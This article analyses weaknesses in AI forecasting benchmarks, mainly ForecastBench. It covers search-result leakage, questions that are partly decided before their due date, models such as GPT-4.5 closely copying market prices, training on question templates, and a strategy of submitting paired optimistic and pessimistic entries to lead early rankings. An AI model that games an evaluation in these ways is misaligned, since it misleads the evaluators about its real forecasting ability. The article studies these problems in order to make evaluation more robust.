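The search engine was the main way later information could leak into this backtest. A search for Google's share price, limited to articles from before July 2024, might still return a page that gives the price in December. Alur and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious results, checked 502 of them by hand, and estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained later information. Removing the flagged material changed the score of a simplified version of the system only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. When they instead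 assigned a forecast of 0.5 to every question with at least five flags, the score was 0.1166.

These checks depend on the flags, and in the hand-checked sample the language model caught only 16 of 25 leaks. A single leaked answer is also enough to spoil a forecast. If leaks occur at random at a rate of 1.65% per result, about half of forecasts that draw on 40 results would include at least one. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the real share should be lower.

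In August 2025, Alur and colleagues also ran a live test, which search leaks couldn't affect. Their system scored 0.1002 on 64 markets that closed within days, compared with 0.1111 for the market price, but the sample was too small to show a real difference. *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't accept backtests as conclusive evidence that a bot matches a superforecaster, and calls for more live tournaments.

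Search rankings can reveal later events, and this leak is harder to filter out than a misdated page. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology. The pages may have been old, but the search engine probably ranked them highly because of the later debate over the origin of COVID-19.

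Including a question in a backtest can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that sees the question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because the question could only have resolved by then if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

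ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid this problem even in a backtest, because they resolve on fixed dates whatever the answer is. Its market questions have the problem if the tester keeps only those that have resolved. Paleka and colleagues conclude that ForecastBench has fewer obvious leaks than other forecasting tests.

### Questions that are partly decided

Even in a live round, some questions cover a period that is mostly over by the due date. Questions from the ACLED template are about the number of events in the 30 days before the resolution date. When the resolution date is seven days after the due date, 23 of those 30 days have already passed.

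For example, suppose that the Philippines averages 12 riots per 30 days and that riots occur independently at a steady rate. A forecaster who knows nothing about the past 23 days should put the chance of more than 12 riots at about 42%. If 11 have already happened, only two more are needed in the remaining seven days, and the chance rises to 77%. If only six have happened, it falls to 2%. If 13 have happened, the answer is already yes.

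This affects only the seven-day forecasts, since the longer ones count only future events. But the preliminary leaderboard first ranks new entries on their seven-day forecasts, and about a fifth of the dataset questions come from ACLED if FRI splits them equally among sources.

Market questions can be even closer to their end when a round begins. The question about casualties in fighting between India and Pakistan covered 2 June to 30 September 2025, and FRI included it in the round of 28 September, when 118 of the 121 days had passed.

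Other outcomes are fixed before they become public. For example, a statistics office may finish collecting a month's prices weeks before it publishes the inflation figure. The no-leakage argument still works if the outcome isn't public on the due date, because an unpublished figure can't be in a model's training data unless someone inside the office reveals it.

Using the riot count so far is fair, because a good analyst would do the same and every team can look up the same reports. A leaked answer is different because nobody could have had it on the due date. Still, scores on partly decided questions depend more on finding recent data than on predicting events, which favours systems that can search the web.

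### Copying the market price

FRI gives forecasters each market question's freeze value, a price about ten days old. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 matched the price exactly, and the median difference was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 led the market ranking at the time, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues say copying works because markets are accurate, but that it shows little about a model's own ability.

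Copying the market price would also have worked well in 2024. Alur and colleagues calculated that the price alone scored 0.096 on the 76 market questions that the superforecasters answered. The best overall model did worse, at 0.109, even though its prompt included the price.

FRI keeps two leaderboards to separate forecasting from copying market prices. Models on the Baseline leaderboard get no market prices or outside tools, while entries on the Tournament leaderboard can use both. Dominus compared FRI's own runs and found median market scores on the Brier Index of 68.1 with market prices and 51.5 without them, the latter barely better than an uninformed guess. FRI told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard, which would remove this control.

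Dominus also tested whether any of 527 entries beat the market. With so many tests, a few entries would appear to win by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were given, which is slightly unfair because the test uses the price on the due date, ten days later. Copying the older price would score 70.93 on the Brier Index, compared with 72.26 for the newer one. Still, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying the older price would.

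Without the correction, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human reference from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which FRI had singled out for its high score on largely the same questions.

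Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds. It estimated that leading models added almost no information beyond the market price, while the superforecasters added far more in their one round.

A good independent forecast will often be close to the market price, so closeness doesn't prove copying. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The market comparison measures how much a forecaster adds to the price, however the forecaster arrived at the answer.

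### Learning the templates

Karger and colleagues offer ForecastBench's published data for training future models. Good Judgment objects that developers can now "teach to the test". It argues that the superforecasters answered the dataset questions blind in 2024, while AI teams today can prepare for them.

A model could learn something from the templates. Paleka and colleagues list only two for ACLED, four for Wikipedia, and one each for DBnomics, FRED and Yahoo! Finance. One of the ACLED templates asks whether a country will have more than ten times as many events as its recent average plus one. The answer will nearly always be no, and a model trained on old rounds would learn this without learning anything about the country.

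Knowing how often something happens is part of forecasting, so it isn't leakage either. But a model that scores well on familiar templates may not do as well on other questions. Paleka and colleagues think that much of ForecastBench measures skill at predicting a few kinds of data series more than general judgement.

Good Judgment gives no data showing that template training has raised scores. Paleka and colleagues ran a suitable test, but on other datasets. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on older questions and tested it on newer ones without giving it any news. It reached up to 80% accuracy on four-choice questions that another team had generated from news articles, where guessing would give 25%. On yes/no questions, where guessing would give 50%, it reached only 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold.

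Researchers could run the same test on ForecastBench by training a small model on early rounds and scoring it on later ones. FRI also plans to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026, which offers another check. If some entries did much worse after the templates changed, that would suggest they had learned the templates.

Similar questions also tend to have similar answers, which makes gambling more attractive. Suppose each share has a two-thirds chance of rising in a good week and a one-third chance in a bad week, and both kinds of week are equally likely. A forecaster who can't tell which is coming should answer 0.5, which always scores 0.25. A gambler who answers two-thirds for every share will average 0.222 in a good week and 0.333 in a bad one. The honest forecaster does better over time, but a team that submits one optimistic and one pessimistic entry would usually have one ahead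 of the honest forecaster after the first week.

This example adapts one by Paleka and colleagues, who say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters gamble this way. Averaging over many rounds makes gambling less rewarding, so early rankings are the most vulnerable to it.

### Comparing models that answered different questions

Because entrants from different rounds answer different questions, FRI subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score.

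For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, a question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the due date. If the market gave a 0.9 probability to an event that didn't happen, its difficulty is 0.81. A forecaster who answered 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.64 and an adjusted score of −0.17. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market, and a forecaster who copies the due-date price always gets zero.

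Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI uses a statistical method called two-way fixed effects. It treats each Brier score as the sum of a term for the forecaster, a term for the question and random noise, and estimates all the terms together. Suppose model B scores 0.02 lower than model A on one set of questions, and model C scores 0.03 lower than B on another set. The method would then estimate that C is 0.05 better than A, although they never answered the same question. Comparing today's models with the 2024 superforecasters takes a long chain of such steps, and each adds some error.

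The method also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. According to Dominus, FRI tested the adjustment in simulations and found that the adjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on unadjusted Brier scores. Simulations can't show whether the assumption holds for real forecasters. On real market questions, Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the market was least certain, so the mix of questions still affects scores. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

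Published market scores can also change even when no forecast has changed. Before converting an adjusted score to the Brier Index, FRI adds back the average difficulty of all market questions. That average rose by 37% between April and August 2026, which lowered the superforecasters' market score from 80.3 to 75.6. Market scores from different dates therefore aren't directly comparable.

### An ageing human baseline

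The superforecasters' answers are now more than two years old. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, objects both to their age and to how they were collected. It says the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although its research found that teams do better than individuals, and had little chance to update their forecasts. It also says it typically uses at least 16 superforecasters per question for even a basic client project, about twice the average in 2024.

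These are fair objections to the claim that AI has matched the best that people can do, but they matter less for the narrower claim that AI has matched this group's 2024 median. The Forecasting Research Institute makes only the narrower claim and acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It also says the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

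By early December, FRI had not published results from the superforecaster round it planned for autumn 2026. With new forecasts, people and current models would again be answering the same questions, so the long chain of comparisons would no longer be needed. The new forecasts wouldn't settle Good Judgment's complaint about teamwork unless FRI also changed how the superforecasters work.

Metaculus avoids the ageing problem by recruiting professional forecasters for each contest. Wilson reports that the best bots trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The contests use different questions and a different scoring method from ForecastBench, but their results support FRI's finding that the gap has nearly closed. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking.

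### Simulated worlds

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid leakage in *ForecastBench-Sim* by asking about invented worlds. They run games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The forecaster gets a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities.

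In a generated world, the outcome may already exist when the model answers, but only the researchers have it. This method therefore relies on secrecy rather than on timing, as ForecastBench does. Outcomes are available immediately, and every model can answer the same questions. If the outcomes leak, the researchers can generate new worlds. Searching the web doesn't help either, because nobody has written about these civilisations and no market has priced their futures.

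Skill at forecasting Freeciv games may not carry over to the real world. Across 30 models, scores on the simulated questions correlated at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for the shortest forecasts but only 0.17 for forecasts 150 turns ahead. The game has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, and the 4,655 yes/no questions come from only ten templates, so a model could still learn the patterns. Lee and colleagues present the simulation as a supplement to real-world tests.
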